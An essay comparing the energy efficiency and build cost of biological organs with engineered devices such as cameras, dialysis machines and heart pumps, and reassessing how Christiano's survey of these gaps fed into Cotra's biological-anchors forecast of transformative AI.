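Dynamic range was the eye's strongest point in 2011, and sensors have improved most in it since. Sony (2026) announced a 4K security-camera sensor that reaches 96 dB in a single exposure. When a pixel fills with charge, the excess spills into a small capacitor instead of being lost. Android Authority reports that a Sony phone sensor with the same technology reaches 100 dB. Tohoku University's *Development of a 3D-stacked CMOS Image Sensor with 120dB Dynamic Range* (2025) describes a stacked chip that uses the technology.

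The highest dynamic range, 156 dB, comes from a SPAD sensor. Images from earlier SPAD cameras turned white in bright light because photons arrived too fast to count. Instead of counting them, Canon's sensor measures how long the first photon takes to arrive (Canon, 2025). If the average wait is a millionth of a second, about a million photons are arriving per second. The sensor also uses about 75% less power per pixel. In a demonstration, it picked out pedestrians 120 metres away at 0.1 lux, half the light of a full moon. PetaPixel's *Canon Shows Off Prototype SPAD Image Sensor* (2026) reports that Canon was still showing prototypes, not a finished camera, in January 2026.

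SPADs are also extremely fast, though image quality is lower at their highest speeds. Each pixel in a SPAD frame records only a one or a zero, so an image with n bits of brightness per pixel needs 2ⁿ − 1 frames. The camera in *High Frame-Rate Mid-Infrared SPAD Camera* (2026) takes 100,000 one-bit images a second but only 400 eight-bit images, which use 255 frames each. People stop noticing flicker at around 60 flashes a second. The eye is even slower in near darkness, because it adds up light over as long as 300 milliseconds, according to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*.

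Event cameras come closest to copying the retina. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Event Vision Sensor*, trace the design to an attempt to imitate rods. An event camera doesn't take frames. Each pixel remembers a brightness, I₀, and sends a signal only when the current brightness I has changed by a set proportion:

|ln(I / I₀)| > threshold

The pixel then stores the new brightness and waits for the next change. The rule depends on ratios, so it works in both sun and shade. A pixel that detects no change sends nothing. Prophesee's *GENX320 CN1* (2026) lists a dynamic range of more than 140 dB, timing as fine as a 10,000-frame-per-second camera's, and power use as low as 3 milliwatts. But the sensor has only about 100,000 pixels, and a camera that reports changes is a poor choice for photographing a still scene.

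| Device | Pixels | Dynamic range | Images per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye | 126 million photoreceptors, 1 million nerve fibres | About 66 dB at once | About 60 in good light | 3–100 mW for the retina |
| Stacked sensor from the Swiss research centre CSEM (2024) | 0.3 million | 120 dB | 30 | 1.33 mW |
| Prophesee event camera | 0.1 million | More than 140 dB | Equivalent to more than 10,000 | From 3 mW |
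| SPAD tested on a telescope | 0.002 million | – | 96,000 | – |
| Canon SPAD prototype | 2.1 million | 156 dB | – | – |
| Sony IMX927 | 105 million | – | 102 | – |

The details of the Sony IMX927 come from Vision Systems Design's *Sony to Release New High Speed, High Resolution Sensor* (2025). For resolution alone, Canon has a 410-megapixel sensor (Canon, 2025), with over three times as many pixels as an eye has photoreceptors.

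The dark limit has narrowed as well. Prophesee gives 0.05 lux as the least light its sensor can work in. If that means light falling on the scene, a surface that reflects 20% of it has a brightness of

0.2 × 0.05 / π = 0.003 candelas per square metre

This is only about three times Skorka and Joseph's limit for the eye. Canon (2023) developed a SPAD camera that uses long broadcast lenses to film subjects several kilometres away in colour, even in darkness. Its large lens collects far more light than a pupil can, but this advantage doesn't come from the sensor.

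### Power and build cost

*A 90 µW at 1 fps and 1.33 mW at 30 fps* (Rüedi, Quaglia and Graf, 2024) describes the CSEM sensor in the table. At 30 frames per second, the sensor uses 1.33 milliwatts, less than half of Skorka and Joseph's figure of 3 milliwatts for the retina. Its dynamic range of 120 dB is almost as high as the figure they used for the eye, but it has far fewer pixels than the retina has photoreceptors.

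The retina's power use is also uncertain. Stanford gives a tenth of a watt for a retina weighing half a gram, about 30 times Skorka and Joseph's figure. At the brain's average rate of 20 watts for about 1.4 kilograms, half a gram of tissue would use 7 milliwatts. Photoreceptors need more energy than most brain cells, particularly in the dark, when their channels stay open and they must keep pumping ions out. The true value probably lies between the two estimates.

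At its current power per pixel, CSEM's sensor would use about 550 milliwatts if it had as many pixels as the retina has photoreceptors. It would use 4.3 milliwatts if it had only as many pixels as the optic nerve has fibres.

| Pixels needed to match the eye | If the retina uses 3 mW | If the retina uses 100 mW |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million, one per photoreceptor | Sensor uses 180 times as much | Sensor uses 5.5 times as much |
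| 1 million, one per nerve fibre | Sensor uses 1.4 times as much | Sensor uses 1/23 as much |

For ordinary daylight vision, engineered sensors are between two orders of magnitude worse than the retina and one order of magnitude better. Christiano's estimate of three orders of magnitude relied on a camera from 2003 and is now too high.

The calculation leaves out some factors that favour the eye and one that favours the camera. At 60 frames a second the sensor would use about twice as much power. Its noise is equivalent to 11 electrons, so it can't detect the single photons that a rod can. The retina also uses its power to combine and compare signals, which a camera usually leaves to a separate processor. But a sensor with one pixel per nerve fibre would have the same sharpness everywhere, whereas an eye uses most of its fibres for the centre of its view.

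Eyes take much less energy to make than cameras. One rough estimate converted the $15 price of a phone camera into energy and concluded that an eye takes about a million times less energy to build, after allowing for the number of pixels. As with solar panels, calculating energy from price gives too high a figure. Making finished chips takes roughly 1–2 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre. A phone's main sensor is a little under a square centimetre, in two or three layers, so about 3 kilowatt-hours is a reasonable figure. The same estimate used 0.005 kilowatt-hours for building an eye's tissue. The sensor therefore takes about 600 times as much energy to make as the eye, with no correction for pixels needed now that some phone cameras have 200 megapixels.

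### What cameras can do that eyes can't

An eye has to produce a fresh image several times a second, but a camera on a tripod can keep its shutter open for 30 seconds, which is 100 times as long as a dark-adapted eye collects light for each image. A lens with a 36-millimetre opening also lets in about 26 times as much light as a 7-millimetre pupil. Together, these give the camera about 2,600 times as much light from a star, which is why an ordinary photograph of the night sky shows far more stars than the photographer could see.

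Cameras can also use light that no eye detects. Birds and many insects see some ultraviolet, but cameras exist for everything from X-rays to radio waves. The mid-infrared SPAD camera records wavelengths too long for silicon to absorb, so the light must be converted to a shorter wavelength before it reaches the chip.

The other main difference is that a camera keeps an exact record. An astronomer can measure a star's brightness from the numbers in an image, add a thousand images together, or compare tonight's image with one taken ten years ago. With a SPAD that stores each photon's arrival, the user can even choose the exposure time afterwards. *Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging* (2026) points out that this allows a choice between a sharper picture of a moving object and a less noisy one.

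## Is there a typical gap between natural and engineered designs?

There is no typical gap in the energy that natural and engineered designs use while running. Across the seven comparisons below, engineered designs range from about ten times better than biology to a few hundred times worse, and the median is near parity. The gap in the energy needed to build them is more consistent. In four of five cases, the device takes a few hundred times as much energy to make as the organ or plant.

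Paul Christiano's informal survey gave a different answer, which became part of the evidence behind a well-known AI forecast. Several of the survey's entries change a lot once measurements replace guesses. The forecast's dates were too late, mostly for reasons unrelated to the survey.

### Christiano's survey

Christiano wrote the survey around 2018. It is eight pages long and gives each gap in orders of magnitude.

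| Engineered system | Compared with biology | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 3 worse | Energy use |
| Artificial heart | 1–2 worse | Energy use |
| Solar power | 1 better | Efficiency |
| Solar power | 4 worse | Payback time |
| Chemical energy storage | 2 worse | Payback time |
| V100 graphics chip | 1–2 worse | FLOP/s per watt |
| V100 graphics chip | 4 worse | Energy to manufacture |
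| Light detector | 3–4 worse | Overall performance for its power |
| Locomotion | 2 worse | Energy use |

Christiano concluded that engineered devices are typically 2–3 orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing adds another 2–4 orders of magnitude. He found the gap "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent" compared with earlier expectations.

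In the six table entries that concern operation rather than manufacture, engineered designs average about 1.75 orders of magnitude worse, but the entries range from 1 order better to 3–4 worse. Some entries also disagree with Christiano's own calculations, which put chemical energy storage about 3 orders behind and the chip's manufacturing cost about 5 behind, while the table lists 2 and 4.

The locomotion entry has no calculation. The survey's notes on movement list things to look at later. They compare the smallest drone, 40 millimetres across, with the smallest flying insect, at 0.15 millimetres. They also compare a 20 kg robot arm that lifts 5 kg with a 4 kg human arm that lifts 20 kg. Neither comparison gives the energy an animal or machine uses to travel.

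#### Turning prices into energy

To estimate the energy needed to make a device, Christiano divided its price by $0.05, roughly the price of a kilowatt-hour. For an organ, he took the food energy in its fat and protein and added 15–30% for assembling them. A dialysis machine that costs $15,000 and serves 15 patients comes to $1,000 per patient, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A kidney contains about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. The gap is five orders of magnitude, which Christiano reduced to four because medical equipment is notoriously overpriced.

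A machine's price covers much besides energy, whereas the figure for an organ covers only energy. Christiano thought this might bias the comparison in evolution's favor by up to a factor of ten. The bias is about sevenfold for solar panels but about 100-fold for a phone camera, even after correcting an arithmetic error that doubled the survey's figure. Because the bias varies this much, no single correction can fix the manufacturing estimates.

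The figures for organs are probably slightly too low. Christiano notes that predators are said to recover about 10% of the energy their prey consumed. So an animal's body holds roughly a tenth of the energy it has consumed, and much of the rest was used to stay alive rather than to grow.

### Artificial kidneys and hearts

A dialysis machine pumps a patient's blood past a membrane, and waste passes through the membrane into a cleaning fluid. Christiano estimated that the machine draws 2–3 kilowatts for ten hours a week, an average of about 170 watts. Christiano had no measurement of the kidneys' power use. They make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, so Christiano assumed they use about 0.5% of its 80 watts, and rounded up to 0.5 watts.

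But kidneys use far more energy than their weight suggests. They filter the blood many times a day and then pump most of the salt and other useful substances back. According to *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds*, human kidneys are 0.4% of body mass but account for 8.2% of resting energy use, which would be 6.6 watts out of 80. *Learning from the kidney* gives their energy use as 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, nearly twice the brain's rate. For 300 grams of kidney, that comes to

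440 × 0.3 × 4,184 / 86,400 = 6.4 watts

The sodium pumping alone takes about 33.5 kilocalories a day, or 1.6 watts, according to *Substrate- and Calcium-Dependent Differential Regulation of Mitochondrial Oxidative Phosphorylation and Energy Production*. That is three times Christiano's figure for both kidneys.

If the kidneys use 6.4 watts, the machine uses about 27 times as much energy as they do, down from 340 times. But it also filters less. A typical machine clears waste from about 200 millilitres of blood a minute, but it runs for only ten hours a week, so its average over the week is 12 millilitres a minute. Healthy kidneys filter around 120, so the gap for the same amount of filtering is about 270-fold. That is close to Christiano's estimate, although the two corrections are unrelated. The kidneys also make hormones and control blood pressure, which the machine doesn't.

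A dialysis machine uses much of its energy to heat the cleaning fluid, whereas a kidney receives blood that is already warm. The fluid typically flows at half a litre a minute, and heating it from 15 °C to body temperature takes nearly 800 watts. Designers could recover most of that heat, but they have little reason to try because the machine runs on mains power.

#### Heart pumps

Christiano put the heart's power at 2.5 watts and found only that an artificial heart draws "much less than 50 watts". The usual long-term heart-assist device today is the HeartMate 3, according to *Cardiovascular Physiology During Mechanical Circulatory Support*. It is a small rotary pump that takes over most of the left ventricle's work of pumping blood around the body. *Impact of an Accessory for Left Ventricular Assist Devices on Device Flow* gives its power consumption as 3 to 7 watts.

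The heart uses more energy than Christiano assumed. *Relating tissue/organ energy expenditure to metabolic fluxes in mouse and human* puts its use at 176 kilocalories a day, or 8.5 watts, and the share given in *Scaling of organ masses* works out to about 7 watts. So a pump running on 3 to 7 watts of electricity uses no more energy than the heart. Counting the losses in a gas-fired power station, the grid and the battery, the pump needs 7 to 17 watts of fuel, or about 1 to 2.4 times what the heart uses.

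Moving five litres of blood a minute at normal pressure takes only about 1.1 watts of mechanical power, so the heart and the pump both waste most of their energy.

Pumps have also become lighter. Christiano compared a 6 kg pump with a 0.3 kg heart. The HeartMate II, an earlier model than the HeartMate 3, weighs 375 grams (*Rotary mechanical circulatory support systems*), although patients must also carry a controller and batteries. The heart still has other advantages. It can raise its output up to sixfold during hard exercise, and it doesn't need new batteries every 10 to 17 hours. The HeartMate 3 also has to change speed every two seconds to reduce the risk of blood clots.

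#### The organs nobody has copied

Christiano points out that a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make many artificial organs useless, so few people have tried to build them. The liver does many jobs that nobody understands well enough to copy. Engineers could build a machine that extracts energy from food, but they can't yet build a small intestine that works inside a body. A survey like this one therefore includes mainly the artificial organs that engineers have built reasonably well, which makes the average gap look smaller than it would if every organ were included.

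### The revised comparison

The table below lists the reworked organ entries alongside the results for flight, motors, solar cells and cameras. Each gap describes the engineered design relative to the natural one, and a dash means the survey had no figure. The table omits the survey's two entries for computer chips because they depend on how much computation the brain does.

| Engineered and natural design | Measure | Christiano's gap | Revised gap |
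|---|---|---|---|
| **Running** | | | |
| Airliner, godwit | Cost of transport | – | 1.2–1.6 times better |
| Motor, muscle | Work per unit of fuel or food | – | From 1.3 times worse to 3 times better |
| Four-legged robot, human runner | Cost of transport, counted from fuel | 100 times worse | 1.6 times worse |
| Solar panel, crop | Sunlight stored as fuel in a year | 10 times better | About 10 times better |
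| Image sensor, retina | Power for equal pixels | 1,000–10,000 times worse | From 180 times worse to 23 times better |
| Heart pump, heart | Fuel or food per second | 10–100 times worse | From level to 2.4 times worse |
| Dialysis machine, kidneys | Power | 1,000 times worse | 27–270 times worse |
| **Building** | | | |
| Solar panel, water plant | Payback time | 10,000 times worse | 170–1,100 times worse |
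| Gas storage plant, liver | Payback time | 100 times worse | 240–1,700 times worse |
| Phone camera sensor, eye | Energy to make | 1,000,000 times worse | 600 times worse |
| Dialysis machine, kidneys | Energy to make | 10,000 times worse | About 300 times worse |
| Motor, muscle | Energy to make a kilogram | – | 2–10 times worse |

If we use the middle of each range, the median running gap is about 1.5-fold in biology's favour. These cases contradict Christiano's claim that the gap is typically 2–3 orders of magnitude. Only the dialysis machine clearly falls short of its biological counterpart by more than a factor of ten, and its designers had little reason to save energy. The cases also vary too much for the median to predict the next one. The middles of the ranges for solar panels and dialysis machines are almost 1,000-fold apart.

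The result also depends on which examples are compared. The airliner is more than six times as efficient as a barn swallow, if that is the bird chosen instead of a godwit. An insect-sized drone, however, is less efficient than a butterfly.

For energy storage, Christiano compared the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with an industrial plant that uses electricity to make methane and then liquefies it. At market prices, the plant takes about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as went into building it, while the liver takes about 12 hours, a 1,700-fold gap. If price overstates the energy used to build the plant by a factor of seven, as it does for solar panels, the gap falls to 240-fold. The liver's figure depends on what Christiano called a "wild guess" that a fifth of the organ is available for the task.

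The new figure for the dialysis machine assumes a weight of 80 kg and 100 megajoules per kilogram, a fairly high value for machinery. That comes to about 150 kilowatt-hours for each of its 15 patients, compared with about 0.5 for two kidneys. Including the filters and tubing that patients use up at each session would raise the machine's figure.

Something like a typical gap remains for building, with four of the five cases between about 170-fold and 1,700-fold. That gap is much smaller than the 4–7 orders of magnitude that Christiano's two ranges imply together. The agreement among the four cases is partly luck, since each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. The exception is the motor, which has less fine structure than a solar cell or an image sensor. A motor delivers around ten times as much peak power per kilogram as muscle, so it may even take less energy to make than muscle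 of the same power.

### How the survey entered an AI forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the survey in two places. The report forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using biological quantities as "anchors". Christiano was one of the project's technical advisers.

The first use was to estimate how large the AI would have to be. Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ for the AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes two kinds of evidence behind this tenfold penalty: the survey of evolved and designed systems, and a comparison between existing AI systems and animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. For instance, Cotra judged an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft* to be about as impressive as a honeybee.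 The penalty was smaller than Christiano's 2–3 orders of magnitude, partly because a useful AI would not need every skill that evolution gave the brain.

A tenfold penalty on size has a larger effect on training. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs in the time it takes to process what a person processes in a second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K·P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, and H, the "horizon", is how many seconds of experience each example lasts. Cotra assumed that P rises in proportion to F and took α to be about 0.8. Training compute therefore grows as F to the power of 1.8, and ten times the size means

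10^1.8 = about 63 times the training compute

or nearly two orders of magnitude.

#### The lifetime anchor

The second use concerned Cotra's lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra thought this was too little to train a transformative AI and raised the middle of the estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP.

One of Cotra's reasons was that AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and the *StarCraft* player on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some knowledge that an AI would have to learn. Another reason came from the survey. Cotra likened the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a device uses while running, and the FLOP of a whole lifetime to the energy needed to make the device.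 Christiano had found larger gaps for making things than for running them. Cotra gave these gaps as 3–5 orders of magnitude for making things and 1–3 for running them.

The revised table supports this adjustment better than it supports the penalty on size. A build gap of a few hundred to a thousand is close to the 1,000-fold shift that Cotra chose, while a running gap near 1 would justify no penalty. But this depends on an analogy between training and manufacturing, which is weakened by the fact that every eye has to grow separately, whereas a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost.

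Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, arguing in part that if so little computation were enough, some wealthy company would already have built a transformative AI. The anchor could also be right if the AI needed only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s, but its design would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than the brain's. Cotra thought such a large advantage was inconsistent with the record of other technologies, and the revised table supports that judgement, since the largest clear advantage it shows for engineered designs in energy efficiency is tenfold.

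Developers passed the unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, and the result supported Cotra's doubts about it. According to Epoch AI, Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, which was not a transformative AI.

### What became of the forecast

Cotra combined six anchors and compared the result with how much computation developers could afford each year. Cotra forecast a 10% chance that transformative AI would be possible by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100, but warned when releasing the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

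By 2026 the median looked about twenty years too late. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the forecast's premises had held up. More computation kept producing better AI, and Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. The main mistake was about algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to reach the same result with less computation.

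| Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation (hardware and algorithms together) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow task with a clear score. But later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. Cotra had said that the estimate for algorithms was the part of the model that had received the least work.

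Alexander's explanation relies on a recalculation by John Crox, who put the measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model. The median moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but forecasters have seen the same growth rates, so their agreement is not an independent check.

#### How much the penalty mattered

The one-order penalty made the forecast later, so it contributed to the error, but not by much. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, a requirement that is 100 times higher delays the result by

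years = log(100) / log(g)

This gives 3.6 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and 1.9 years at the actual rate. Even Christiano's full gap, taken as 2.5 orders of magnitude, would have raised the training requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude and added eight years at the expected rate.

The growth rate has a much larger effect because it applies to the whole distance, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The real difference was bigger because Cotra expected growth to slow in later decades.

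The penalty was also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate it adjusted. In an interview on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that the estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The choice of anchors also made little difference, according to Alexander. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, he says, and a model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date.

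In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift made the forecast look less sensitive to algorithms than it was, because the changes partly cancelled out. Alexander assumed faster progress in algorithms, which brings the date forward, but also slower progress in chips and a lower limit on spending, which push it back.

### Shah's tests

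Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had called the argument from other technologies crazy. In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Shah explained that the worrying part was the assumption that, at any one time, the gap between natural and engineered designs is about the same in every field. Nothing about how wings, kidneys and computers work suggests that the gap should be the same, and the only support for the assumption was Christiano's eight pages. Shah did not blame Cotra's employer for leaving the question there, because the few people who could do the work had more important projects. But Shah listed what it would take to believe the assumption, and the comparisons above can be used to test much of that list.

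#### Fixed measures

Shah said that the claim can't hold for every measure, so someone has to state in advance which ones it covers, clearly enough for another person to repeat the work. Otherwise, a survey could find almost any gap, depending on the measure chosen. For example, a solar panel is ten times better than a crop at storing sunlight, but it takes about 2,500 times as much energy to make as the same area of leaf.

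One reasonable rule is to count all the energy a device uses while running, starting from fuel or food, for the same output. The running half of the revised table roughly follows this rule, and its gaps still vary almost 1,000-fold. A stricter rule would include only measures that have been under strong pressure to improve in both evolution and engineering. That excludes the dialysis machine, and the remaining six cases range from ten times better to about three times worse, taking the middle of the camera's very wide range. The gap is then more consistent, but it centres on no difference rather than on two or three orders of magnitude.

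Shah also asked how the gap should apply to AI. It could apply to model size or to training computation, and the survey doesn't establish which. Cotra applied it to both, with different values.

#### The same gap in 1950 or 2000

Engineering fields have improved at different rates, so if the gap between natural and engineered designs were the same in every field today, it could not also have been the same in every field in 1950 or 2000.

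- **Flight:** The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a cost of transport about ten times the godwit's. The Vickers Vimy, a bomber from the end of the First World War, was less than three times as high. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter of the 1940s, was about level with the godwit, and the 747-400 has been slightly ahead since the late 1980s.
- **Solar power:** The first practical silicon cell, in 1954, was about 6% efficient. Typical panels reached about 13% by 2000 and 22% today. Counting the losses in making hydrogen, that is roughly 3, 7 and 12 times as good as a crop.
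- **Motors:** Large electric motors were already about 90% efficient in 1950. Most of the improvement since then has come from power stations, which have roughly doubled in efficiency.
- **Cameras:** Christiano estimated that digital cameras of the early 1990s performed 1–2 orders of magnitude worse than those of the late 2010s.

Computer chips improved faster than any of these. Christiano estimated that their energy efficiency rose by about three orders of magnitude between 2000 and the survey. So even if chips and aircraft were equally far behind biology in 2018, they could not have been in 2000. The build gap has changed as well. Christiano put the price of solar panels in the 1960s at about 100 times today's. If the energy needed to make them has fallen by even a factor of 10, their payback time was around ten times longer then.

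#### A theory of why the gap should be constant

Shah sketched a possible supporting theory. Evolution and engineers both search through possible designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, how well each has done might depend mainly on how much each has searched, whatever the field. The gap at a given date would then reflect the difference in their search effort, and it would be about the same for wings as for brains.

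The condition that designs are far from the best possible fails in several of these cases. The record silicon cell reaches 96% of its physical limit. A good motor's efficiency can rise by only a few per cent more, and tortoise muscle comes close to the maximum work a molecule of ATP can do. When designs are near their limits, more searching barely improves them, and the gap between the natural and engineered versions depends mostly on where those limits lie. The theory might still hold for manufacturing, where neither nature nor engineering is obviously close to a limit. It would then have to explain why motors are so much closer to muscle than solar panels are to leaves.

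#### More cases

Shah's simplest request was for more examples. Twelve comparisons from a handful of fields are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when people chose them because the data were easy to find. The plan that AI Impacts published in December 2019 listed 32 candidate problems, including jumping, tensile strength, adhesion, heat insulation, producing sound and detecting chemicals in the air. The twelve comparisons touch on about eight of them.

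The plan also has a better rule for choosing problems than Christiano's survey did. It includes only problems that both evolution and engineers "would perform better on if they could". For each problem, the group intended to collect figures for the best natural design and for engineered designs over time. It wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution, and whether progress sped up or slowed down around that point. It also wanted to know how efficient the first matching designs were, how similar they were to evolution's, and how much longer engineers needed to find a design that was also more efficient.

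Shah's test of the gap over time needs this kind of data, but the project page still describes the work as in progress and without results. The group has completed a study of only one of the four problems examined here, flight, and that study compares efficiencies but does not answer these questions.

For long-distance flight, it is possible to answer some of them roughly. In 1946 a US Navy patrol plane, a Lockheed Neptune, flew about 18,000 kilometres without refuelling, further than the record godwit. This was 43 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The plane weighed about 39 tonnes at take-off and burned around 23 tonnes of petrol, so its average cost of transport was

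(43 million / (9.81 × 18 million)) × ln(39 / 16) = about 0.22

The godwit's efficiency was between 0.20 and 0.27, so the first aircraft to match the bird's range also matched its efficiency. Petrol and fat hold similar amounts of energy per kilogram, so a plane that starts with a similar share of its weight as fuel must be about as efficient as the bird to fly as far. For a problem such as detecting light, where a camera can draw more power, the first design to match evolution's performance could be far less efficient.

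## Why does evolution win on some measures and engineers on others?

Biology tends to lead where parts have to be tiny or built with few resources, and where engineers have little reason to save energy. Engineers tend to lead where heat, metals or concentrated fuel help, especially if wasting energy is expensive. Industry makes ammonia with between a quarter and two-thirds of the energy that nitrogen-fixing bacteria need. Biologists disagree about how close organisms are to the best possible designs. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures CO₂ in photosynthesis, seems to be slow partly for chemical reasons, but plants probably don't have the best possible version.

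### Selection favours offspring

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, so efficiency at any one job matters only as far as it helps with that. Paler leaves at the top of a crop would let surplus light through to the leaves below, and the field would store more energy. But in the wild, much of that light would reach a neighbouring plant instead, so a leaf that absorbs more light than it can use can still benefit its plant by shading a competitor. Solar panels don't have to compete for light in this way, which is one reason they convert so much more of it than crops do.

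### Growth and repair at body temperature

An organism has to build itself from food, water, air and dissolved minerals, at temperatures its proteins can survive. It also has to stay alive while it grows. These requirements help to explain biology's lead in build cost, though the obvious explanation, that factories need furnaces and leaves don't, accounts for little of the gap between panels and leaves. A panel takes about 2,500 times as much energy to make as the same area of leaf, and it is about 350 times as heavy. Per kilogram, the gap is only

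2,500 / 350 = about 7

A leaf saves energy mainly by being thin. It can be thin because the plant will replace it within months, while a solar panel can't repair itself and needs glass and a frame to survive decades of hail and wind.

This also explains why motors looked like an exception among the build costs. The comparison between motors and muscle was per kilogram, and its result of 2–10 times worse is consistent with the panel's factor of seven.

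For image sensors, by contrast, the gap per kilogram is even larger than the 600-fold gap per device, because a phone's sensor weighs well under a gram and an eye weighs about seven grams. The energy goes into fine structure, which chipmakers create in hundreds of steps in clean rooms. Cells assemble equally fine structures from molecules that fold and stick together on their own.

### Designs that evolution cannot abandon

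Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, so evolution can't take a design apart and start again. Engineers can, and their prototypes don't have to work.

Engineers fixed a flaw in cameras that evolution has left in vertebrate eyes. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres lie in front of the photoreceptors and leave the eye through a hole, which causes the blind spot. Early image sensors also had their wiring in front of the light-sensitive layer, where it blocked some of the light. Manufacturers turned the chip over, and the new sensors were common in phones within a few years. Vertebrates have kept their arrangement for about 500 million years. It does little harm, because the fibres are nearly transparent and mostly avoid the centre of vision.

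In photosynthesis the loss may be much larger, since the two light-absorbing systems absorb overlapping wavelengths, which roughly halves the efficiency. Shifting one of them to absorb infrared light would require a new pigment, new proteins to hold it and changes to the chemistry that follows, and a plant with only some of these would probably do worse than its neighbours.

### Heat, metals and concentrated fuel

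Engineers can burn fuel at temperatures that would destroy any tissue. The highest possible efficiency of an engine that runs on heat is

1 − (temperature of surroundings / temperature of heat source)

with both temperatures in kelvin. For a gas turbine at 1,800 K in air at 290 K, the limit is 84%. For a body at 310 K in the same air, it is 6%. No animal could get far on a heat engine, and muscles avoid the limit by turning chemical energy into movement without first turning it into heat. The two routes have different losses but similar totals, which is why motors supplied by a power station are only slightly more efficient than muscles.

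Heat gives engineers a larger advantage in power and speed. A jet engine burns fuel much faster than the same weight of muscle, which is limited by how fast blood can bring it oxygen. An airliner can therefore fly many times faster than a godwit while using about the same energy per kilogram per kilometer. Metal wires also carry signals much faster than nerves, which have to pass charged particles through a membrane at each point along their length.

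### Engineers minimise money

Wild animals often run short of food, so wasting energy can leave them with fewer offspring. Engineers save energy when it is expensive compared with their other costs.

The two artificial organs in the revised survey both come from medical engineers, but they differ in how much saving energy matters. The battery-powered heart pump uses at most 2.4 times as much energy as a heart, while the mains-powered dialysis machine uses 27–270 times as much as a pair of kidneys. The dialysis machine uses about 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $75 at Christiano's price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A year of dialysis costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States, so halving the machine's energy use would save almost nothing. For airlines, by contrast, fuel is often around a quarter of all costs, and aircraft have come much closer to the best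 that physics allows.

### Size

When an object shrinks to a tenth of its length, its surface area falls 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold. Effects that depend on surfaces, such as friction and heat loss, therefore become more important. Diffusion, the random spreading of molecules, becomes much faster. The typical time to diffuse a distance x is

t = x² / (2D)

where D is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for oxygen in water. Oxygen crosses a cell 10 micrometres wide in about 0.025 seconds, but would take seven hours to cross a centimetre. Cells can move many of their supplies for free, while anything much larger needs a pump.

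Heat is a particularly bad problem for small motors. Without gears, the heat at a robot's joint is (torque / motor constant)². In motors of the same design, the square of the motor constant is proportional to the fifth power of length. A motor a tenth as long that delivers the same torque per kilogram therefore gives off 100 times as much heat per kilogram, but has only ten times as much surface per kilogram to lose it from. Muscle doesn't have this problem, because its working parts are molecules of the same size in a mouse and an elephant. This difference, the behaviour of air around small wings and the weight of batteries all help to explain why insect-sized drones do so much worse than insects, even though airliners match the best birds.

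### How close to optimal are organisms?

All these causes are compatible with organisms being well designed within their constraints, but people have long disputed whether organisms are. The dispute matters for forecasting because if evolution had come close to the best possible brain, engineers would have little room to improve on it.

Biologists often study the question with optimality models. A model specifies the options open to an organism, the constraints on it and the quantity that selection should maximise, and then predicts what the organism will do. If the prediction fails, the biologist changes one of the assumptions. Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, defend the method as a way to test ideas about constraints. They don't claim it shows that selection produces optimal solutions.

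In 1981, Ewald Weibel and Charles Richard Taylor proposed a bolder hypothesis, symmorphosis, which holds that no part of a body has more capacity than the whole system needs. They tested it on the path that oxygen takes through a mammal. According to the encyclopedia entry *symmorphosis*, the heart, blood, muscle capillaries and mitochondria were well matched to the demand, but the lungs were not. The entry also notes that many parts serve several systems, so a part that looks too large for one job may be the right size for another. However, *Isometric spiracular scaling in scarab beetles* reports that across adult vertebrate species, the lungs' capacity for passing oxygen into the blood rises with body size at the same rate as metabolism.

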